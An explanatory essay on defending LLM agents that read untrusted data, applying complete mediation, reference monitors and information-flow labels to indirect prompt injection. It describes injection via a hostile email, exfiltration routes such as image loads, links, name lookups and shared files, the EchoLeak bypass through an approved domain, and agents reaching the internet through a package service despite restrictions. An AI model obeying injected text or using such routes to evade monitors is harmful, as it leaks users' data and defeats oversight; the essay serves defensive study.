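# Complete Mediation and Secure Information Flow in LLM Agents That Read Untrusted Data

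## What happens when an agent reads data it cannot trust?

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading mail or running commands, that ordinary software then carries out. Agents now write code, browse the web and manage inboxes, which requires them to read text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Whoever wrote that text may be able to change what the agent does. Two principles of computer security, both decades older than language models, are relevant to this problem. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to a protected resource, and secure information flow restricts where data may go, however many steps it takes to get there. Applying either one requires knowing how an agent runs and who might attack it.

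### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The software first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's task. It converts this text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and runs the model on them. The model produces new tokens, which form either a final answer to the user or a tool call, a request that the software run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer.

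Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so an email fetched at the third step is still there at the thirtieth. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request, but the prompt's growth is limited by the context window, the total number of tokens the model can read and generate in one run. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of the conversation.

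Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the loop down as a pair of functions. The model M takes the history of messages h and the list of tools T. A tool f takes the state of the world d (the mailbox, the files, the web) and some arguments, and gives back a result along with a new state d′:

M(h, T) → a tool call or an answer

f(d, arguments) → (d′, result)

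The loop appends every call and every result to h. An outsider cannot edit h directly, but one who can write to part of d, for instance by sending an email, can influence the result of a call that reads that part. The result is then added to h, where it can influence everything M produces afterwards. The model only emits requests, and the surrounding application decides whether to carry them out, so the application can check each request first.

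### One sequence of tokens

Developers use roles to mark the source of each message. Every item in a Codex prompt has one, and Bolin lists them from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Many agents have another role for tool results. Before the model runs, software joins the messages into one string. A chat "is still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Special control tokens mark where each message starts and ends, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model learns to follow them through training.

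Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison has become dangerous. His December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a language model has no separate slot for data and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection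 was.

An agent that reads untrusted data is exposed to indirect prompt injection. Someone places instructions in the data, the agent fetches it, and the model follows the instructions as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when most people assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service and on code-completion tools, and listed assistants that read and send mail among the likely targets.

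Training helps to some extent. OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by how far each source deserves trust, and reports that this makes them more robust to injections in tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how well models internally follow the marks that assign each passage a role. The researchers trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model was assigning to each token. The training texts were identical except for their role marks, so the classifiers could learn only from the marks. When text was written in the style of one role but marked as another, the classifiers mostly reported the role that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This last result is a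 correlation, but it fits the explanation that models identify a passage's role largely by its style.

### A mail assistant and one hostile email

An assistant might have two tools, one that searches the user's mailbox and returns messages, and one that sends a message from the user's account. The user asks it to summarize the week's mail about a project and send the summary to a manager. Costa and colleagues use nearly the same task. When nothing goes wrong, the model requests a search, the software returns ten messages, the model writes a summary and requests a send, and the manager receives it.

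Suppose a stranger wrote one of the ten messages, and it contains an instruction to send something from the mailbox to an outside address. The search result goes into the context window, which puts the stranger's instruction in the same sequence as the user's request. If the model follows it, the software receives a well-formed call to a tool that the task needs anyway, and the stranger hasn't had to break into anything. Security engineers have long used the name "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

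*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan et al., 2025) sets out a threat model that fits the example. The attacker knows the victim's email address and can write to it, but has no other access. The attacker has not compromised the victim's device, password, mail server or agent software, and cannot control the developer's instructions or the user's request. The agent's permissions also limit the damage, so the attacker cannot use an assistant to delete mail if the assistant lacks permission to delete it.

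The attacker also sees very little. Costa and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot see the model's inputs or outputs, only the effects of certain tool calls. For the mail assistant, such an effect might be a message that arrives in the attacker's inbox or a request that reaches a web server the attacker runs. If neither arrives, the attacker cannot tell whether the search never returned the email, the model ignored it, or something blocked the send.

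Measured success rates for such emails vary widely. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on almost exactly this set-up. Participants wrote an email into a simulated mailbox, a simulated user made a fixed request, and the model had a tool for sending email. Participants could not see the model's output, but the organisers told them which stages of an attack had worked, which is more than a real attacker would learn. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts. About 29,000 of those made a model call the sending tool correctly, and about 3,000 also got past the defences in place. When the researchers replayed collected attacks on other models, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. Later models resisted better. Of 500 new attacks the team generated from the successful patterns, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on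 GPT-5.2.

In June 2026 Willison reported on a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Wu and colleagues, however, hijacked all 63 email-agent applications they tested. An attack's odds of success depend on the model, the software around it and the attacker's skill. Even low odds give limited protection, because an attacker can easily send another email.

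### The security boundary

One response is to keep improving the model, and another is to stop relying on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from security researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, takes the second approach. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. The operating system has to handle every request safely, even if the program is malicious.

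An agent system has trusted and untrusted parts. The trusted parts form the trusted computing base (TCB), which must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The policy defines which actions and movements of data are allowed. The TCB contains the policy, the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, and the reference monitor, which checks each request against the policy before it takes effect. The model, the contents of its context window and, in general, the tools and whatever they return are untrusted, but any part of a tool that helps enforce the policy belongs to the TCB. Only an authorised user, an administrator or the developer may set the policy, so text in an email cannot expand the agent's permissions.

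In the mail assistant, the monitor sits between the model's tool calls and the mail server. If the policy allows sending only to addresses inside the user's company, the monitor blocks the model's request to send to an outside address, even when the stranger's email has full control of the model. Under the position paper's definition, no security violation has occurred, because the forbidden action never took effect.

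The paper assumes that the attacker has no access to the model's internals and has not already breached the TCB. It makes no assumption about the model itself, which might be well behaved, careless, misaligned or carrying a hidden backdoor. The model might also attack the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests. Because the security argument does not rely on the model behaving well, it also holds if the model is replaced and covers mistakes as well as attacks. A more robust model still helps, since fewer bad requests reach the monitor.

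Researchers disagree about which parts of an agent to trust. Costa and colleagues count the model and the tool descriptions as trusted configuration, though they accept that hostile data can manipulate the model and that it makes mistakes even without such data. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise most defences for assuming the tools are trustworthy, and point to a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public catalogue of one popular agent. A monitor that approves a call to such an add-on also allows behaviour it has not checked. Whichever parts are trusted, a monitor will let through an action the user would have forbidden if the policy permits it.

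### The lethal trifecta

By Willison's test, an agent is open to exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who is not allowed to have it, if it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to send, no contact with an attacker's instructions, or no way to send the data out.

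The mail assistant has all three, and the mailbox accounts for two of them because it is private and full of text by strangers. Removing the sending tool may not prevent outward communication, because Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that loads an image, and a link that the user might click.

The agent's ability to send data out is usually still the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out. Willison welcomed it because it uses fixed rules that no model can override. Injected text can still reach the model and spoil its answers. David C relays a different rule from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the mail assistant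 loses its sending tool as soon as it opens a stranger's message, which protects the mailbox but also stops the assistant from sending the manager the summary.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two widens the test. Its third property is the ability to change state or communicate externally, so it also covers harms that involve no theft, such as an assistant deleting mail on a stranger's instruction. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of the three properties in any one session. Both tests are coarse by design. They classify agents by what they can do, so they can't be used to tell safe outgoing messages from dangerous ones when an assistant's job requires all three capabilities.

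### Two different questions

Complete mediation and secure information flow both work at that finer level. Complete mediation requires every request for a protected resource to pass through the monitor, while secure information flow restricts where a piece of data may end up, regardless of which requests carry it there.

The mail assistant can fail at either complete mediation or secure information flow alone. Mediation fails if the monitor checks every send, but the window that displays summaries also loads images from the web and those requests bypass the monitor. Data can then leave through the image requests, however careful the policy on sending is. Information flow can fail even when the monitor checks every request. Suppose its only rule is that mail must stay inside the company, and the assistant sends the manager a summary the user asked for, which includes a colleague's medical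 details from another thread. The monitor allows the email because the recipient is permitted, but the manager should not have received those details. Qu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and an instruction hidden in a log file causes the report to include the user's secret settings. The user wanted that email sent to that person, so a check on the action alone would find nothing wrong. The check also has to consider where the contents came from.

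## What does complete mediation require?

The usual statement of complete mediation comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on multi-user computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is one of their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." An object is anything that needs its own protection, such as a file, a stretch of memory or the mail assistant's mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder picture each object behind a wall with a door, where a guard decides who may enter.

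Their first example is a computer that runs several users' programs in one memory. A hardware register holds the limits of the area that the current program may use, and the hardware compares every memory reference with those limits. This stops one program from reading another's data only if programs cannot change the register. The settings that a check relies on therefore need as much protection as the data, so a second check lets only the supervisor, the controlling part of the operating system, load new limits. A third ensures that a user's program can switch on the supervisor's privileges only by handing control to the supervisor.

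Checks also have to work while a system starts up, recovers from a failure, shuts down or undergoes maintenance. If the mail assistant starts before the monitor has loaded its policy, or a repair script resends queued messages straight to the mail server, requests get through unchecked. Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, helps by having the system refuse any access that nobody has explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused and may go unnoticed for years.

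The guard also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks, because those results must be updated whenever someone's authority changes. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents and requires a check on every attempt, not only the first. If the user lets the assistant email a contractor in March, that approval should not still work in June, after the contract has ended.

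### The reference monitor

Three years before the tutorial, a panel working for the US Air Force had described a component to do this checking. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel's main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presents the panel's answer, the reference monitor. It compares each attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (data, a program or a device) with a table of authorised operations. If A[s, o] is the set of operations that subject s may perform on object o, the rule is:

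allow s to perform r on o only if r ∈ A[s, o]

For the mail assistant, the entry for the mailbox might contain "read", and the entry for addresses inside the company might contain "send".

Anderson distinguishes this idea from the hardware and software that carry it out, which must meet three conditions. They must run on every reference, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A program that can skip the check can break the policy, so it becomes part of the security machinery and must itself meet the other two conditions. If an attacker can tamper with the check, its results can't be trusted. For example, if the assistant can edit the file that lists permitted recipients, a stranger's email could lead it to add an outside address. The monitor would then allow messages to that address, even though it was applying the list correctly.

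The size condition exists because nobody can rely on a check without knowing that it works in every case. Attacking the system is a poor way to find out because, as Anderson points out, a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown. Ordinary use also reveals little, since users seldom try forbidden routes. The remaining option is close inspection, which is feasible only for a small mechanism. A language model acting as the monitor would fail this condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also objects that there is no formal specification of what such a model should allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended policy.

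Anderson's example of a system that fell short was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse fully. It was not tamperproof either, since several teams had broken into it.

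Anderson acknowledges that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the hardware works, and other measures protect the building and the communication lines.

### Five ways out of the mailbox

Even if the mail assistant's developer puts a careful check on the tool that sends email, data can still leave by other routes, and a different piece of software makes the request for each route.

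| Route | Where the data travels | What makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Send tool | In the message | The mail software, after a tool call |
| Link in an answer | In the web address, when the user clicks | The user's browser |
| Image in an answer | In the image's web address | The window that displays the answer |
| Name lookup | In the name of the computer to contact | The operating system |
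| Shared file | In a document that outsiders can open | The file-storage service |

The check on the send tool covers only the first row. Links and images can also leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it is requesting, and that websites commonly log those addresses. Any private text in the address therefore reaches whoever runs the site. Images and link previews load in the background, so the user may see nothing unusual.

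A name lookup happens even earlier. Before a computer contacts a machine by name, it must find that machine's numerical address, and its query can reach a server that the name's owner controls. The query can deliver data even if no connection follows. The shared file needs no outgoing message because the outsider retrieves it.

Under complete mediation, several programs can share the job of guarding all five. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and another for network traffic, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. Some routes are awkward to check. For example, the user clicks a link in a browser, perhaps on a different device, so the agent's software has to inspect the link before displaying it or warn the user before it opens.

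OpenAI's defence lets an agent fetch an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. Otherwise the agent must try another site or the user must approve the request. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. This broader coverage is closer to complete mediation than a check on one tool, although OpenAI's guarantee covers only leaks through the address itself.

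Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A developer might reasonably leave a route unchecked after establishing that no private data can reach it. But someone first has to list the routes, and the list grows whenever the assistant gains a tool or its display starts supporting a new kind of content.

### A complete check can still be wrong

A monitor that checks every request may still enforce a bad policy, such as one that permits mail to anyone in the company when the user meant only the project team. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a policy captures the user's intent is an open research problem.

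The monitor may also be unable to interpret the actions it checks. People state policies in terms such as "do not share sensitive data", while the monitor receives a function name and a string of characters. The position paper calls this difference the semantic gap. Older systems narrow it by checking at several layers. For instance, an operating system can control which files a browser may write, but it cannot identify cookies, so the browser controls which cookies go to which site. An agent turns a broad request into low-level actions without these intermediate layers. If the assistant can run arbitrary commands, a monitor may inspect every command and still not detect that one of them sends mail.

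Each kind of failure needs a different repair. An unguarded image load needs a new check, an overly permissive rule needs tightening, and an unrecognised command needs a monitor that works at another level or an assistant with fewer commands. The categories can overlap in practice. The position paper counts an attack that used encoded data to get past an input filter as a failure of complete mediation, but one could also say that the filter checked the data and failed to recognise what it encoded.

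### Between the check and the use

A check can be correct when it is made but outdated by the time the program acts on it. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) quotes a 1974 description of this problem, in which a program checks that an operation is valid, something changes the facts behind the check, and the operation goes ahead anyway. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

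*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives the example of a mail server adding a message to a user's inbox file. The server checks that the file's name leads to an ordinary file, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the server writes the message there. Bishop and Dilger attribute the flaw to a change in the binding of a name to an object between one reference and the next. Programmers can often avoid it by opening the file first and checking the open file, which no one can swap for another, or by combining the check and the use in one indivisible operation.

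Shortening the gap is less reliable. In 2004 two researchers proposed repeating the check many times, so that an attacker would have to win a long series of races. A year later another team slowed the checks down and won almost every race.

Agents have much longer gaps, because the model needs time to think. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that look at a web page, choose an action and then carry it out, often seconds later. They write s_c for the state of the page when the agent looks and s_u for its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when the page has changed and

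Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In one test, the user wants a ticket for at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. All ten agents in the study failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that identified buttons by their place in the page's code, rather than on the screen, often handled layout changes. No design prevented failures when a price changed or a one-time code expired. The study's defense records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if it finds any. This leaves a gap on the order of a tenth of a second between the check and the action, which can't be eliminated because browsers offer no way to freeze a page.

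The same gap exists between tool calls. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 realistic tasks and judged that in 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. They counted opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Merging pairs of calls into single tools cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only these two studies of the problem, so evidence on agents is still thin.

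In both studies the agent does the checking, but an external monitor can make the same mistake. If it approves an email with a shared document attached, and a colleague edits the document before the email is sent, the recipient gets a version the monitor didn't approve. The monitor should approve a fixed copy and make sure the mail server sends that copy.

### The confused deputy

Checks can also go wrong when one program acts for another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' code, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system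 let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had checked the request, but it could not detect that the compiler was using its own permission on behalf of a user who lacked it. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first let programs choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also required permission.

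Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

The mail assistant is in the compiler's position when it follows instructions in a stranger's email with the user's authority. A capability to write only to the manager would limit what the stranger could achieve, but it would not remove the confusion. A programmer can write a compiler that always uses the right capability for each job, whereas a language model chooses among its capabilities after reading the stranger's text and may choose wrongly.

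Complete mediation has to cover what other services can be made to do on the agent's behalf. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which could not send email by itself. Its chat window automatically loaded images, but only from approved domains, so the attack sent the image request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, restrictions blocked their direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make outside requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as a failure of complete mediation.

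### After access is granted

Complete mediation controls whether a request may go ahead, but not what the recipient does with the information afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a taxpayer who releases income details to a tax adviser and wants to prevent the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They call such continuing restrictions "strings on information". In 1975 they found that few computer systems attempted them and none implemented them completely.

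The summary that reveals a colleague's medical details to the manager needs the same kind of restriction. The monitor's table has entries for the mailbox and the manager, but it doesn't record which thread each sentence in the outgoing message came from.

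## What does secure information flow require?

A program allowed to read a secret and send messages can send the secret, as the mail assistant did with the colleague's medical details. Checking each access separately does not prevent this.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, found the same gap in the operating systems of the time. They controlled each access as it happened, but did not account for the routes that permissions opened up in combination, and relied on programs to handle properly whatever they read. Studying the permissions more closely does not solve the problem, because Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had recently shown that, for systems built on a table like Anderson's, no general procedure can decide whether a permission will eventually leak to a given program. Denning therefore looked for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer, and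 separated the right to read information from the right to pass it on.

### Labels and the join

In Denning's model, everything that can hold information, including files, program variables and users, has a security class, now usually called a label. The notation A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Information flows from one place to another whenever the value in the first affects the value in the second, so the definition covers summaries and calculations as well as copies. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the → relation does not allow.

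Most useful data comes from several sources. The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is the label for anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. If a program computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, security requires

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) → label(b)

If the label of b is fixed, as it is for the manager's inbox, the system refuses any operation that would violate this condition. If the label can change, as it can for an agent's context window, the system raises it until the condition holds. Some labels, such as users' clearances, have to stay fixed. If a user's clearance rose to match what they read, anyone could get top secret clearance by opening a top secret file.

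Denning derives the properties of the arrow and the join from the requirement that the rules be consistent:

- A → A, because copying a value onto itself reveals nothing.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. A program that may copy from A to B and from B to C can already move data from A to C, so a rule against doing it directly would achieve nothing.
- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same label, because data can move freely between them.
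- A → A ⊔ B and B → A ⊔ B. Otherwise an input could not flow into a result computed from it.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊔ B → C. A program could copy both inputs into places labelled C and combine them there.

The last two properties make the join the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both A and B. If the set of labels is also finite and includes one whose data may flow to every other label, the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a join and a greatest lower bound.

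Because of the second property, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation in it is secure, so a monitor can check one step at a time and never has to search for indirect routes.

The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret. Military classifications have more levels, ordered from unclassified to top secret. Labels can also be sets. Denning gives the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. The join of two labels is the union of their sets, so a report drawn from medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

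### Why secrecy and trust run in opposite directions

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to give "security" and "compromise" precise meanings. Their model deals with confidentiality, and a later report from the same organisation, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), states its two main rules compactly. If sl gives the security level of a subject s or an object o, then

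s may observe o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s)

s may modify o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o)

The first rule stops people from reading above their clearance. The second stops a program that has read secret data from writing it into a less secret file, even if the program is malicious. ADEPT-50, a 1960s time-sharing system, apparently lacked this protection for existing files. Denning concluded from its published description that a process with top secret clearance could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one.

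The 1977 report then introduces an integrity model, now called the Biba model after its author. A subsystem has integrity if others can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code. The report compares a direct threat to integrity to an assault with a knife, and an indirect threat to an assault with poisoned food. In a computer, an indirect threat is data or code that a malicious program prepared and a trustworthy program later uses. To block it, a system has to know where the information originally came from and how it travelled. A stranger's email to the mail assistant is an indirect threat.

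The strict version of the integrity policy uses the same two rules with the inequalities reversed. With il for the integrity level,

s may observe o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

The directions differ because the harm comes from secret data getting out and untrusted data getting in. For confidentiality, public opening hours may go into a confidential memo, but the memo's contents must not go onto a public web page. For integrity, the user's instructions may go into a log that anyone can write to, but a line from that log must not be used to decide who receives the user's mail.

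Both policies still fit Denning's lattice if the permitted direction of flow is always towards the more restrictive label, from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data one label of each kind, and also describe a finer-grained version in which the labels are sets of people.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | public → secret | trusted → untrusted |
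| Label as a set of people | Everyone who may read the data | Everyone who may have written it |
| Join of two sets | Intersection | Union |
| Join of {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} | {B, C} | {A, B, C, D} |

Combining sources shrinks the set of permitted readers, because a reader needs permission for every source. It also enlarges the set of possible writers, because the writer of any source may have influenced the result.

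Integrity labels can catch attacks that contain no instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and saves its details. On Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice. If an attacker put their own account number on the invoice, the agent can do what the user asked and still pay the attacker. A search for suspicious instructions could miss a plain account number. If the saved number keeps its untrusted label, the payment tool can refuse it.

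### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies sets of readers to an ordinary office problem with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered email in an inbox. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. An agent working alone might include them in its reply to him to be helpful.

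Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the join of their labels:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent may not send him the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the first message, its label would have included him:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

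The agent could then send the reply by itself. Priya is not in this result because she did not receive Marco's message, so the agent could not send her the same text by itself.

The check does not depend on what the reply says. A reply that thanks Marco for writing and mentions no figures also gets the label {Alex}, because Priya's message was in the agent's context when it wrote the reply. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's message, the check would have allowed the reply. This caution makes the guarantee reliable, since nobody has to judge whether a sentence reveals something about sales. It also causes unnecessary refusals, and over a long session it can lead to label explosion, traditionally known as label creep, in which nearly everything carries the most restrictive label.

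The same calculation solves the problem of the medical details. The thread's label doesn't include the manager, so neither does the label of any summary that draws on the thread.

### What a program can reveal without copying

So far the data has moved by explicit flow, in which a program copies a value or computes something from it. A program can also reveal a secret through what it chooses to do:

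```
reply := "no"
if salary > 100000 then
    reply := "yes"
```

Anyone who sees the reply learns whether the salary is above 100,000, even though no line copies the salary into the reply. Denning calls this an implicit flow. It occurs even when the third line does not run, because the reply "no" reveals that the salary is not above 100,000.

An agent's actions can reveal private data whenever that data determines what the agent does next. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier a standard thank-you note if the board has approved the contract. The note contains nothing from the board's minutes, but the supplier can infer from receiving it that the board approved the contract.

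To catch implicit flows, a system can label the program's current position as well as its data. J. S. Fenton designed an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, that does this. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the label of the condition to the label of the position, and it restores the old label on the way out. Every assignment inside the branch must then satisfy

label(data) ⊔ label(position) → label(destination)

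In the salary example, the position inside the branch is secret, so the machine blocks any write to a public reply. Fenton proved that this is enough for secure information flow when all labels are fixed, even though the machine makes no check when it skips the branch.

The proof fails if labels can change while the program runs. Fenton's own counterexample starts with a secret a that is either true or false:

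```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Both b and c start out public. If a is true, the second line does nothing, so c remains false and public. The third line sets b to true, and because the condition it tested was public, b stays public. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and marks it secret. The third line does nothing, and b remains false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a public label. The machine updates the label of c only when it writes to c, so the label doesn't reflect what the absence of a write reveals about a.

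One repair is to undo, after each branch, any change that raised a label. Denning instead has the compiler add an instruction that raises the label of c whether or not the branch ran. Another option is to check the whole program before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compiler check that can prove that supposedly public results do not depend on confidential inputs. Checking in advance also closes a leak in run-time checks, where a program deliberately attempts forbidden operations so that its owner can read the secret from the log of refusals. However, the compiler needs the program's full text and a declared label for everything the program uses.

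### Covert and side channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. The customer wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence that the program has failed, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson calls preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

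The service can leak the data through ordinary routes, such as storing it in a file, sending a message, or keeping it in memory until the owner next calls. Other routes are harder to close. The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the amounts on it can encode data. Restricting the form of the bill can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but removing it entirely takes more drastic measures. The service can also encode data by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect as slowdowns.

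Lampson calls the last route a covert channel, because nobody intended system load to carry information. Even with interference from other programs, a suitable code can get a message through however small the effect on the load is, though perhaps very slowly. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides, lists timing channels, which convey information through when something happens, as one kind of covert channel. A side channel uses the same kinds of effect, but the term usually refers to accidental leaks. For instance, the length of an encrypted message may reveal something about its contents.

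Labels do not automatically cover these channels. Denning's model explicitly excludes covert channels, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length.

Total isolation would confine the service, but a program that can call nothing else is of little use. Lampson offers a weaker rule, that any untrusted program the service calls must also be confined. The customer should determine what goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer could compute the bill in advance from published prices. The operating system might slow the service down or add meaningless disk activity until the system load matches what the customer specified. This can be inefficient, and a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit how much data the channel can carry. All of these measures depend on knowing which channels exist, and Lampson doubted that there would ever be a rigorous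 way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Noninterference

Labels and access rules are mechanisms, so they are a poor way to define security. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that definitions based on access control give no guidance where the mechanism proves inadequate. It is also easy to build a system that follows such rules exactly but is obviously insecure. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define security using only what people do and what they see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

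Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from the group G removed. Then G does not interfere with the group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G))

Military secrecy becomes a set of such statements, one for each pair of levels: users at or above the higher level must not interfere with users at or below the lower one. If G is the source of all the secret inputs, the equation means that those inputs do not affect what the observer sees.

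The definition covers every possible sequence of commands, so nobody can test it case by case. Rushby proves a version of a result called the unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to single steps. Two states of the system count as equivalent for a user if they look the same to that user. A system satisfies noninterference if three conditions hold for each user:

- In equivalent states, the same action by the user produces the same output.
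- If two states are equivalent, they are still equivalent after the same action in both.
- An action by someone who must not interfere with the user leads to a state equivalent to the one before it.

The proof adds one action at a time to the sequence and shows that the full and purged versions always lead to states that look the same to the user.

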